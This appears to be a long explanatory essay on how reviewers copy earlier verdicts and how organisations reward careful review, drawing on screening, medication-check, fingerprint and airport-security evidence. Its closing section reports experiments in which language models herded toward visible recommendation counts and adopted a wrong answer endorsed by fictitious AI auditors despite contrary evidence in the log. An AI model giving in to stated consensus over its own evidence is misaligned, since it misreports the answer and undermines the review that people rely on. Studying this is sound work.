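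With the same reviewers as before, the cascade starts even sooner. After one refusal, the odds that an item is good are 0.29 to 1, and favorable evidence raises them only to 0.76 to 1. The second reviewer therefore refuses everything the first refused, including 20% of the good items, and those items are never accepted.

Zhang (2010), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied American patients waiting for a kidney transplant. Patients on the waiting list are offered each available kidney in turn, and can accept it or let it pass to the next patient. Zhang found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse too. As a result, some usable kidneys went to waste despite the shortage.

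A patient may refuse a kidney for reasons that don't apply to the next patient, such as a poor match in size. Zhang's simulations suggest that patients would have used kidneys more efficiently if they had known why earlier patients refused them. The simulations rely on a model of how patients reason, but sharing the reasons makes sense because later patients could then ignore refusals that don't apply to them, instead of counting every refusal against the kidney.

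### Radiologists who can see the first reading

Breast screening provides the best field evidence on copying, because a programme can hide the first radiologist's decision from the second without changing anything else. A programme in the south of the Netherlands did this in alternate months between July 2009 and July 2011, a period covering 87,487 examinations in all. It recalled any woman whom either radiologist wanted to recall, so the two radiologists formed a polyarchy.

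The programme recalled 3.3% of women when the first radiologist's decision was hidden from the second, and 2.8% when it was visible. Hiding the decision also meant that screening detected 83% of the cancers that came to light at screening or within the next two years, compared with 76%. For every 1,000 women, it led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found at screening. The difference in the number of cancers found could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in the share detected is harder to explain that way (p = 0.01).

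A further analysis covered 84,927 examinations from the programme. With hidden decisions, 830 of the 1,452 recalls came from only one of the two radiologists, and 622 came from both. With visible decisions, 346 of the 1,188 recalls came from only one, and 842 came from both. The two groups were of similar size, so second radiologists who could see the first decision probably joined more of their colleagues' recalls and made fewer of their own. One radiologist's vote was enough for a recall, so only the drop in second radiologists' own recalls changed what happened to the women.

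English screening centres send disagreements between two readers to a third reader or a group for arbitration. Among women attending their first screen in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, second readers agreed with 74.7% of the first reader's recalls when they could see them and 69.8% when they couldn't. Seeing the recalls therefore removed about one in six disagreements over them. When the first reader had given the all-clear, second readers recalled 2.3% of the women whether or not they could see that verdict.

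| | Netherlands, hidden | Netherlands, visible | England, hidden | England, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Share of cancers detected | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

When the first decision was hidden, recalls were higher in the Netherlands but lower in England, probably because the two countries handled disagreements differently. A Dutch radiologist who disagreed with an all-clear sent the woman for tests. In England, a second reader who disagreed with a recall sent the case to arbitrators, who could dismiss it.

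The Dutch comparison is also more reliable, because most English centres chose a single method, and those that hid decisions may have differed in other ways. First readers at those centres also recalled fewer women, 5.1% compared with 5.4%, though they had no earlier verdict to copy. Six centres used both methods, and their recall rates showed the same pattern.

Copying a better reader can be sensible. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations in north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. Pairs that agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration, but de Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement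 and the number of cancers detected. This is only mildly reassuring, because there were just 11 readers and the data didn't include cancers that appeared between screenings, where missed cases would show up.

The identity of the first reader matters too. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment, reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, that second radiologists had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from an AI system rather than a colleague.

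### Nurses who know what to look for

Researchers watched nurses at work in an Australian children's hospital. When two nurses checked a medicine, the first nearly always primed the second by sharing details of it. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they carried out a required double-check, and 71 when they skipped it or left it incomplete.

Priming may not make a check worthless, though. For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask a colleague for a check. They did so for 416, and only seven of those checks were independent, but the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they chose to double-check. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, so many requests probably came from someone who was unsure. A colleague who knows that there is a real doubt has a reason to check carefully. But because nurses chose which doses to double-check, the checks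 may not have caused the difference.

Independent checks were too rare on those wards to measure their effect, and other research has the same gap. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviews 13 studies and finds insufficient evidence that double-checking prevents errors. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

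A randomised simulation published in 2026 tested independent checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. Sometimes they checked alone, and sometimes a second nurse also checked separately. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors alone and 77.7% in pairs.

If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 88.6%. The second nurse added about half of that expected gain. This is partly because some errors are hard for anyone to spot, but the nurses also relaxed. Those with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and their pairs did no better than a single nurse. A first checker has no verdict to copy, so separating the two checks couldn't prevent this drop.

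Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation in which nurses no longer had to double-check high-risk medicines. Errors did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. The old checks may have achieved little, but staff who check less may also notice fewer errors.

### The Madrid fingerprint

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched its database for a match. According to CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006), the search returned 20 candidates, and a senior examiner, Terry Green, declared the fourth a complete match. Green gave this conclusion to two other FBI examiners, who confirmed it.

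The candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On April 13, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI arrested Mayfield anyway on May 6. On May 19, the Spanish police identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print, and Mayfield went free the next day.

Three examiners approved the same false match, and the second and third knew what the first had concluded. The official inquiry gave more weight to other causes, although this sequence looks like a cascade. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the inspector general of the US Department of Justice names six major causes. They include the unusual similarity between Mayfield's prints and those of the man who left the Madrid print, and circular reasoning, as examiners reinterpreted details of the Madrid print after seeing Mayfield's. The six do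 not include a lack of independence in the FBI's verification, which the review discusses among other potential sources of error.

The three matching verdicts are therefore weaker evidence of copying than they seem. A second examiner who didn't know Green's conclusion would still have compared the same two similar prints and could have used the same circular reasoning. Hiding a colleague's verdict doesn't prevent errors that both reviewers would make from the evidence alone.

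The FBI's response to the Spanish report doesn't fit the cascade model either. A rational cascade that rests on one or two real judgments should be easy to upset, and a negative result from another police laboratory is strong contrary evidence. Yet the FBI failed to re-examine the print after that report, which the inspector general also lists as a major cause. The examiners may have been reluctant to admit a mistake. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) treats concern for reputation as a separate cause of herding.

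The inspector general recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. The follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), reports that FBI examiners now also have to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's prints, a change aimed at circular reasoning.

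### Hiding the earlier verdict

Both 1992 papers support blinding, which means hiding earlier verdicts from later reviewers. Banerjee shows that a large group can do better if the first few people choose without seeing one another's choices, because everyone after them has several independent judgments to go on. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest withholding the first medical opinion from a doctor who gives a second.

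In Banerjee's model, copying harms only those who choose later, so a group of two gains nothing from hiding the first person's verdict from the second. The case for hiding a verdict is therefore strongest when someone will use the resulting disagreement.

In one system, two reviewers from the worked example read every item and a third settles any disagreement. If the second reviewer can't see the first verdict, the system does as well as a committee of three that needs two approvals, passing 90% of good items and 22% of bad ones. If the second reviewer can see it and gives whichever answer is more likely to be right, they will agree with every refusal, even when their own evidence favours approval, so the third reviewer never sees those items. The system then passes only 77% of good items and 15% of bad ones, and its gain per 100 items falls from 34 units to 31. A second reviewer who understood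 the system would answer from their own evidence even when they thought the first reviewer was probably right.

Arbitration can also undo the gain in cancer detection from blinding. In the Dutch data, researchers asked a third radiologist to settle the disagreements after the fact. With hidden decisions, this would have reduced recalls from 3.4% of women to 2.2%, but also lowered the share of cancers detected from 83% to 76%, about the same as with visible decisions and no arbitration. The third radiologist would have dismissed many false alarms, but also some of the cancers that only one reader had spotted.

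Blinding also has drawbacks. In the Netherlands, the main one was extra recalls, though about one in five led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the usual rate. This suggests that radiologists who could see an all-clear had been deferring to it too much, since the recalls they passed over were about as likely to reveal cancer as the ones they made. In England, hiding decisions was associated with about two more disagreements per 1,000 women, a small burden on arbitrators. Independent checks by nurses took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, which adds up on a busy ward.

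Earlier verdicts are harder to hide in a hierarchy, because the second reviewer has to receive refused items as well as approved ones. Otherwise, receiving an item tells the second reviewer that the first approved it. In the worked example, that means reading 100 items instead of 55. Mixing in some items that the organisation knows to be bad takes less reading. If 36.5 genuine items reach the third reviewer, five planted ones are enough to make refusal the better choice when the evidence is bad.

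But if each refusal were final, automatic approval by the third reviewer would be better for the organisation than independent judgment, because a third reviewer who judged independently would stop twice as many good items as bad ones. If a fourth reviewer reread the refused items and approved those with good evidence, the hierarchy would lose only 1.3 more good items per 100 and stop 2.2 more bad ones.

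Blinding also withholds useful information from inexperienced reviewers. De Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified radiologists see the first opinion so that they can learn from it. A junior radiologist might get some of the same benefit by reading first and then seeing what the senior one concluded. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group may also decide better if its least accurate members go first, because the experts who follow are more willing to overrule them.

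The second reviewer could also record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. They can still change it afterwards, but the file then contains both the original and the revised verdict, so an arbitrator can tell whether the two reviewers agreed from the start.

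## What reviewers are rewarded for

Keeping each reviewer's original verdict on file helps an organisation reward careful work. The organisation can't see how carefully someone read an item, so it has to base rewards on something in the record. When several people have handled the same item, the final decision may be a poor measure of how careful any one of them was.

### Paying for the final decision or for agreement with it

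Ye models a first reviewer who reports whether an item is good or bad, followed by others who can change the report. The first reviewer chooses whether to make an effort. The report is right with probability a_H if they do and with a lower probability, a_L, if they don't. Good and bad items are equally common. The later reviewers can't see whether the first one made an effort, so they treat the report the same way in both cases.

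Two numbers describe the later review. Preservation, S, is the chance that it reaches the right decision after a correct first report. Repair, R, is the same chance after a mistaken first report.

Suppose the organisation eventually learns whether the final decision was right, and pays the first reviewer a bonus if it was. If the first report is right with probability a, the reviewer gets the bonus with probability

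aS + (1 − a)R.

The first term covers correct reports that survive, and the second covers mistakes that somebody else repairs. Effort raises a from a_L to a_H, so it raises the chance of a bonus by

(a_H − a_L)(S − R).

If the organisation never learns the truth, it can pay the bonus when the final decision matches the first report. A correct report matches if it survives, which has probability S. A mistaken report matches if nobody repairs it, which has probability 1 − R. The chance of a bonus is then aS + (1 − a)(1 − R), and effort raises it by

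(a_H − a_L)(S + R − 1).

When both differences are positive, agreement is at least as good a measure of effort as the outcome if S + R − 1 is at least S − R, that is, if R is at least one half. S cancels out because preservation helps both measures equally, so the comparison depends only on how others treat mistakes. A careless reviewer who makes a mistake gets the outcome bonus if others repair it and the agreement bonus if they don't.

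Suppose a careful first report is right 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, with S = 0.95 and R = 0.8. If the reviewer values the extra effort of being careful at €9 per item, the smallest bonus that makes it worthwhile is €9 divided by the difference between a careful and a careless reviewer's probability of earning the bonus.

| Bonus paid for | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Gap | Smallest bonus | Average payment per item |
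|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decision | 93.5% | 89% | 0.045 | €200 | €187 |
| First report matching final decision | 87.5% | 65% | 0.225 | €40 | €35 |
| Correct first report | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | €30 | €27 |

Good later review corrects most of a careless reviewer's mistakes, which makes the outcome bonus expensive and means that final outcomes are slow to show who is careful. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one with a 5% chance of error either way, the organisation would need about 420 final outcomes, but only about 35 comparisons between first and final verdicts.

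If the later reviewers copy the first report, S is 1 and R is 0, so the gap is 0.30 for the outcome bonus and zero for the agreement bonus. The final decision is the same as the first report's verdict, so its accuracy fully reflects the first reviewer's care. The two verdicts match however careful the first reviewer was, so agreement is no evidence of care.

Many real reviews fall in between. If the later reviewer in the example signs some reports unread, agreement remains the better measure until that share reaches 37.5%, when repair falls to one half. Before choosing a bonus, an organisation therefore needs to know how often later reviewers correct mistakes. Ye suggests estimating S and R from a sample of cases where the truth eventually came out.

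The outcome bonus can fail even if later review is mediocre. In Ye's numerical example, careful first reports are right 65% of the time and careless ones 55%, and each later reviewer sees only the previous verdict and one new piece of evidence. After ten later reviewers, the final decision is right only 73.5% of the time, but the first reviewer's effort changes that figure by just 0.7 percentage points. By then the decision depends mostly on the later reviewers' evidence.

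The same problem affects the last reviewer when the earlier reviews are good. In the bonus example, someone who copies a careful first report is right 90% of the time, and someone who reviews properly is right 93.5% of the time. A bonus for correct final decisions would have to be about €257 to repay €9 of effort. If the first report were careless, proper review would raise accuracy from 60% to 89%, and a bonus of €31 would be enough.

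### Reviewers who influence the result

Ye assumes that the first reviewer reports whatever they found in the investigation and can affect later verdicts only through that report. Both assumptions matter greatly for the agreement bonus.

A careless reviewer who persuaded everyone else to leave the report alone would collect the agreement bonus every time, while a careful reviewer who didn't try to sway the others would collect it 87.5% of the time. Under the outcome bonus, persuasion would hurt the careless reviewer, because the final decision would be right only 60% of the time instead of 89%. If the hospital paid for agreement, the nurses who primed their colleagues on the Australian wards would have another reason to do so.

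The agreement bonus also fails in an ordinary hierarchy, where a refusal ends the process, because a first reviewer who refused everything would always match the final decision. To fix this, the organisation would have to send refused items to the later reviewers too.

Honest reporting is harder to sustain when bad items are rare. If 95% of items are good and the other numbers stay the same, someone who approves everything unread does better than a careful reviewer on all three measures. The first report is right 95% of the time instead of 90%, it matches the final decision 91% of the time instead of 87.5%, and the final decision is right slightly more often.

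Ye addresses unequal odds by paying different amounts for different combinations of first and final verdicts. An unexpected report that survives review may be stronger evidence of effort than an expected one that survives. In the example, that would mean paying a bonus for refusals that later reviewers uphold. But a reviewer who is free to misreport could then refuse everything and collect the bonus on 24% of items, compared with 6% for a careful and honest colleague. Deducting half a bonus for each overturned refusal would solve this, because most of the indiscriminate refusals would be overturned.

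Real reviewers do distort their reports, as the Swiss loan officers did when they inflated their ratings. A bonus for ratings that the credit officer agreed with might have restrained the loan officers, since a credit officer is more likely to cut an inflated rating, but only if the credit officers were willing to disagree.

### Looking competent by agreeing

Ye's later reviewers want only to be right, and they get their information without effort. Real reviewers often care about their reputations too. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about how the labour market rates them may imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Unlike someone in a cascade driven by evidence, such a manager may imitate a decision they believe is wrong.

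Swank and Visser (2006), in *The Consequences of Endogenizing Information*, apply the idea to two reviewers in a hierarchy. An able reviewer who examines a project always sees whether it is good, while an incompetent one learns nothing, so their judgement is no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows who is able, and the organisation never learns whether the project was good. Two able reviewers always agree, so disagreement makes both look worse. If each has a 50% chance of being able and both follow their evidence, the second reviewer's chance of being able rises to 60% if they agree with the first and falls to 33% if they disagree.

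Swank and Visser find that concern for reputation can discourage the second reviewer from examining the project, even one who would have used the evidence properly. In one version of their model, disagreeing has a direct personal cost. Suppose both reviewers share in a gain of 900 from a good project and a loss of 1,100 from a bad one, good and bad projects are equally common, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of being able. If the second reviewer's evidence contradicts the first approval, the project is as likely to be good as bad, so going ahead has an expected loss of 100. The second reviewer would therefore refuse the project if disagreeing cost less than 100. But if examining the project costs 10 and yields contradictory evidence only 37.5% of the time, it is worthwhile only if disagreeing costs less than about 73. If disagreeing costs between 73 and 100, the reviewer would refuse the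 project after seeing contradictory evidence but prefers not to look for it.

The agreement bonus may discourage second reviewers from overturning a report, because doing so also takes a bonus away from a colleague. The bonus could therefore reduce the repair rate that it depends on.

The first reviewer may forward the project unread so that the second has to examine it. Swank and Visser suggest that an organisation could benefit from putting a less able person first, because the second reviewer then has less reason to defer. They also mention having the two make independent recommendations.

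Reviewers may still have a motive to agree even if the truth later comes out. Scharfstein and Stein argued that reputational herding requires able managers to make similar errors, so that being wrong together looks less damaging than being wrong alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding generally arises without this condition. Suppose 55% of items are good and two reviewers have equally reliable evidence. The first approves an item, but the second has evidence that it is bad. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, leaving the item 55% likely to be good, so a second reviewer who wants to be proved right approves it. If a bad approval does twice as much harm as a good one brings benefit, the organisation would want a refusal, but approving a bad item usually hurts a reputation for being right no more than refusing a good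 one does.

Some field evidence for these motives comes from *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which compares award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability. Its results are broadly consistent with a model in which a high reputation makes people less likely to herd. Analysts publish under their own names and investors can check their forecasts, so the effect may differ for reviewers whose work only a manager sees.

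Blame can also spread to people who share a decision. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2025) finds that declaring one team member responsible can overcome free-riding on a shared reputation, but only if everyone else is protected from sanctions. A hospital would not meet that condition if it named one of two nurses as the responsible checker but disciplined both after an error.

### When watching verdicts encourages conformity

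Watching reviewers' verdicts more closely to prevent these problems can backfire. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes observing an expert's action from observing its consequence. He finds that observing the action can lead experts to act as people expect an able expert to act, whatever their own evidence suggests.

In Prat's example, put in terms of review, a reviewer is equally likely to be able or not, and half the items are flawed. An able reviewer always recognises a flaw but can only guess about a sound item, and a less able one guesses about everything. A reviewer whose evidence points to a flaw therefore has a 60% chance of being able, compared with 33% for one whose evidence points to a sound item. So if the organisation sees both the verdict and whether it was correct, every reviewer wants to report a flaw. In the best equilibrium in that case, verdicts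 are right half the time and the organisation learns nothing about ability from them. If the organisation sees only whether each verdict was correct, reviewers follow their evidence and are right five times in eight.

Here, concern for reputation makes reviewers too strict. In another job, able people might be better at recognising good items, and everyone would then want to approve items to look able.

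Prat also finds that the more reliably an organisation observes consequences, the more safely it can observe actions, because the fear of failure deters conformity. The agreement bonus is meant for organisations that never observe the truth, where that fear is weakest. Ye's calculation assumes honest reports, so Prat's result doesn't contradict it, but in practice the bonus may encourage reviewers to conform.

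### Experts who monitor each other

The agreement bonus rewards reviewers for matching a decision that their own reports may have influenced. In *Monitoring experts*, Azrieli (2021) considers experts who report separately to a decision maker and can't be paid according to the truth. The cheapest contract pays them only if all their reports match. Careful experts' reports tend to match because they all observe the same facts.

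When two reviewers can't influence each other's reports and there are equal numbers of good and bad items, a careful reviewer who is right 90% of the time agrees with an equally careful colleague 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A careless reviewer who is right 60% of the time agrees with that colleague 58% of the time. This gap of 0.24 is slightly larger than the gap of 0.225 for agreement in Ye's sequence.

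Organisations already use similar schemes. Azrieli describes a 2013 pilot at the US National Science Foundation in which grant applicants ranked one another's proposals. An applicant whose ranking was close to the overall ranking moved up in the competition. Customers of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, can give several workers the same task and pay only those whose answers match.

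But experts can also match by all giving the same answer without looking. Azrieli points out that they would have to settle on an answer, which is difficult if they can't communicate and neither answer stands out. In most review work, though, approval stands out. If 95% of items are good, someone who approves everything matches a careful colleague 86% of the time, compared with 82% for another careful reviewer. If both approve everything, they match every time and neither has a reason to start reading. Azrieli's contract sets payments so that misreporting is unprofitable when the others work honestly, but this makes the contract more expensive, and the experts could still decide together to stop working.

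*Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) studies advisers who compete to carry out their own recommendations, such as consulting firms or surgeons. The client does best to consult them one at a time, tell them nothing about earlier advice, and hire as soon as more advice couldn't change the decision. Advisers may still misreport if they think the client's own private opinion carries too much weight in the decision, because the surest way to get hired may be to guess that opinion and recommend it. Consulting more advisers reduces this temptation. Hiding earlier verdicts is therefore not enough to keep reviewers honest if they can guess what the boss wants to hear.

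### Scoring reviewers against known answers

The most reliable reward in Ye's model comes from a direct audit, which compares the first report with the truth, regardless of what happened afterwards. Its gap is a_H − a_L, or 0.30 in the example, and no record of later review can improve on it. With the 5% error rates used earlier, about 20 known answers are enough to tell the careful reviewer from the careless one.

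The organisation only needs to know the truth about some of the items. If it can check one in ten, and the reviewer can't predict which, a bonus of €300 on the checked items gives the same incentive as €30 on all of them. The average payment is still €27 per item. If a bonus that large is impractical, the organisation has to check more often.

An organisation that plants items with known answers doesn't have to wait for the truth to emerge, and it can choose how many of them are bad. That choice matters when flaws are rare, because a reviewer who approves everything would fail every planted bad item. To measure how often a later reviewer corrects a colleague's mistake, the organisation should attach a false approval to the planted item. Otherwise it measures how well the reviewer works alone.

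Many airports do this with a system called threat image projection, in which X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Officers must report these threats as they would real ones. As Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a message tells the officer when they have found or missed a planted threat, or raised an alarm when the machine had planted nothing.

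*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport detected 88% of planted threats, and that earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Planting threats also makes them more common, which should help because people searching for something they almost never see become less inclined to report it.

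The airport needs to count false alarms as well as detections, because an officer who raised an alarm on every bag would have a detection rate of 100%. Long queues discourage officers from doing this, but one who is worried about losing the job could still become somewhat too suspicious.

Planted items work only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 images from the airport's machines. After correcting for the extra missed threats in the sample, 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for bags and suitcases. Officers who learn to spot artificial images could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

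The 34% probably overstates how often this happens at work. The raters had an hour's instruction on what to look for, as much time as they wanted, and a button that outlined the planted object. When asked for a general impression, they judged only 14% of the images to be artificial. The researchers conclude that the system still serves its purpose, which seems reasonable for bags but less so for trays.

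It is harder to establish whether the skill carries over to real threats, because real bombs are so rare. Undercover tests with physical objects come closer to measuring this. According to Police Magazine's *TSA Screeners Fail to Spot Fake Bombs* (2007), undercover agents got bomb materials past officers in 75% of 70 tests at Los Angeles International Airport and 60% of 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare the year before.

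It is unfair to compare these results with the much higher detection rate of 88%, because the undercover tests took place much earlier, in another country, and tested the whole checkpoint instead of one officer looking at a screen. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes expert testers with extensive inside knowledge who use objects as small as a pen cap to find weaknesses in the system. Stored images of ordinary guns and knives are much easier to detect.

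A high score on planted images is good evidence that an officer is paying attention and can recognise the kinds of threat in the image library, but weaker evidence that the officer would find a well-hidden bomb. An airport could learn more by hiding physical test objects in real bags and checking whether the officers who score best on planted images also find the most test objects.

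## How AI reviewers respond to other reviewers

AI systems now write much of the work that needs review, and often review it too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 software engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that human review is under strain.

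In the same survey, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand, though 58% said they understand what such code is meant to do but not every detail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic layers automated checks, AI reviews, and human approval that depends on how risky a change is.

An AI reviewer may learn about other reviewers from its instructions or see their verdicts in the file. It doesn't get bored or want to leave work, so some of the reasons people lower their standards may not apply. But language models learn from human writing and may have picked up human habits from it.

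### Songs with visible recommendation counts

The evidence on copying is the most extensive. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. The new version replaced people with AI agents that were assigned ages, tastes and other traits. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one.

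Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 language models, with 168,480 agents in total. In one world per model, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In each of eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In another eight worlds with strong influence, the list also ranked the songs by that count.

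To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, p, with its share in the independent world, q. They then summed p × log(p ÷ q) over all the songs to get the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they differ more.

The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the Music Lab participants under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. Divergence grows faster than the shift in choices, so nine times the divergence doesn't mean that the models' choices shifted nine times as far. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the independent world, a shift to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.020, while a shift to 80–20, which is three times as large, gives 0.193, nearly ten times the divergence.

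The gap was smaller under strong influence because people followed the crowd much more when the list ranked songs by popularity, not because the models followed it less. Twelve of the 13 models diverged further under strong influence than under weak.

More capable models herded less. Models that don't reason at length before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general capability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. The more capable models were mostly the reasoning models, so the data can't show which of the two matters.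 Newer models are now in use and may well herd less.

A group that herds toward the wrong choices early on may still correct itself later. Hashemi and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each world's recommendations with the ranking from the independent world. Among people, the later half matched better in 15 of 16 worlds, and the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong. Among the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. For all 13 models under strong influence and 12 under weak, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. Capable models herded less but didn't reliably correct themselves, although they might have done so over a longer sequence.

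Recommending songs differs from reviewing in ways that probably exaggerate the problem. A song has no correct verdict, so an agent that follows the crowd isn't making a mistake, and it may even be sensible to treat popularity as evidence of what listeners will like. Each agent also read only four of the 48 songs and couldn't recommend the others, so the counts could affect the outcome by influencing which songs it chose to read. Reviewers who decide which files to read closely make a similar choice, but those who must rule on every item don't. Letting agents pick 12 songs reduced the herding, though the main patterns remained.

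The comparison with people is also rough, because Music Lab participants heard real recordings and downloaded what they liked, while the agents read lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the explanation.

### Auditors who endorse a wrong answer

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) asked models to find an identification number by following three linked facts through a long computer log. They opened the prompt with a wrong guess at the number, then told the model that a team of named AI systems would evaluate its answer and correct any errors. If there were two or more of these auditors, they added that the auditors had already agreed unanimously on that guess. No auditors took part.

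The experiment had 22,500 trials, with three models, 25 line-ups of auditors and 100 texts from each of three AI benchmarks. The benchmarks supplied only background text, not questions for the models to answer. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Background text | No auditor | One auditor, no opinion given | Two auditors who endorse the wrong answer | Five auditors who endorse it |
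|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
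| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

Shehata and Li call the result cognitive loafing and compare it with the bystander effect. But their loafing rate is the share of trials in which a model adopts the wrong number as its final answer, which doesn't measure how much work the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was essentially zero because it almost never gave in to the auditors, and it could have put in more or less effort without changing that figure.

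Conformity seems to explain most of the result. The models almost never adopted the wrong guess when there were no auditors, even though it was in the prompt. Announcing one auditor without giving its opinion usually made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when the auditors endorsed the wrong number. If shared responsibility had made the models less careful, five auditors should have lowered accuracy more than two, but accuracy was usually higher with five. This comparison is imperfect because the larger teams also contained a different mix of named systems.

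The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion, though it is informative only for the SWE-bench texts. There, a separate AI judge scored GPT-5.4 on how many of the three facts it cited, from 1 for none to 5 for all. The score was 4.94 without auditors and 3.40 with two, so GPT-5.4 still found much of the evidence. Its score for pointing out the contradiction fell much further, from 4.84 to 1.63, and it gave the auditors' answer in 74% of trials. GPT-5.4 may have worked somewhat less, but it seems mostly to have set aside what it found. With the other two sets of texts, it wrote down little of its reasoning even without auditors, so a short explanation there isn't evidence of less effort.

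Going from one auditor to two in the experiment changes both the size of the team and what the team believes. Two more conditions would have separated the explanations better, one announcing two auditors without an opinion and the other announcing a single auditor who endorses the wrong number.

GPT-5.4's accuracy also depended on which auditor the prompt listed first. With the GAIA texts, it was right 37% of the time when the prompt listed a Claude auditor before a GPT one, and 61% of the time when the GPT auditor came first. The log contained the same evidence in both cases, and that evidence was enough to answer the question.

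### Judges that make the same mistakes separately

AI reviewers can agree on a wrong answer without copying one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

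Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help to predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err on the same items. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

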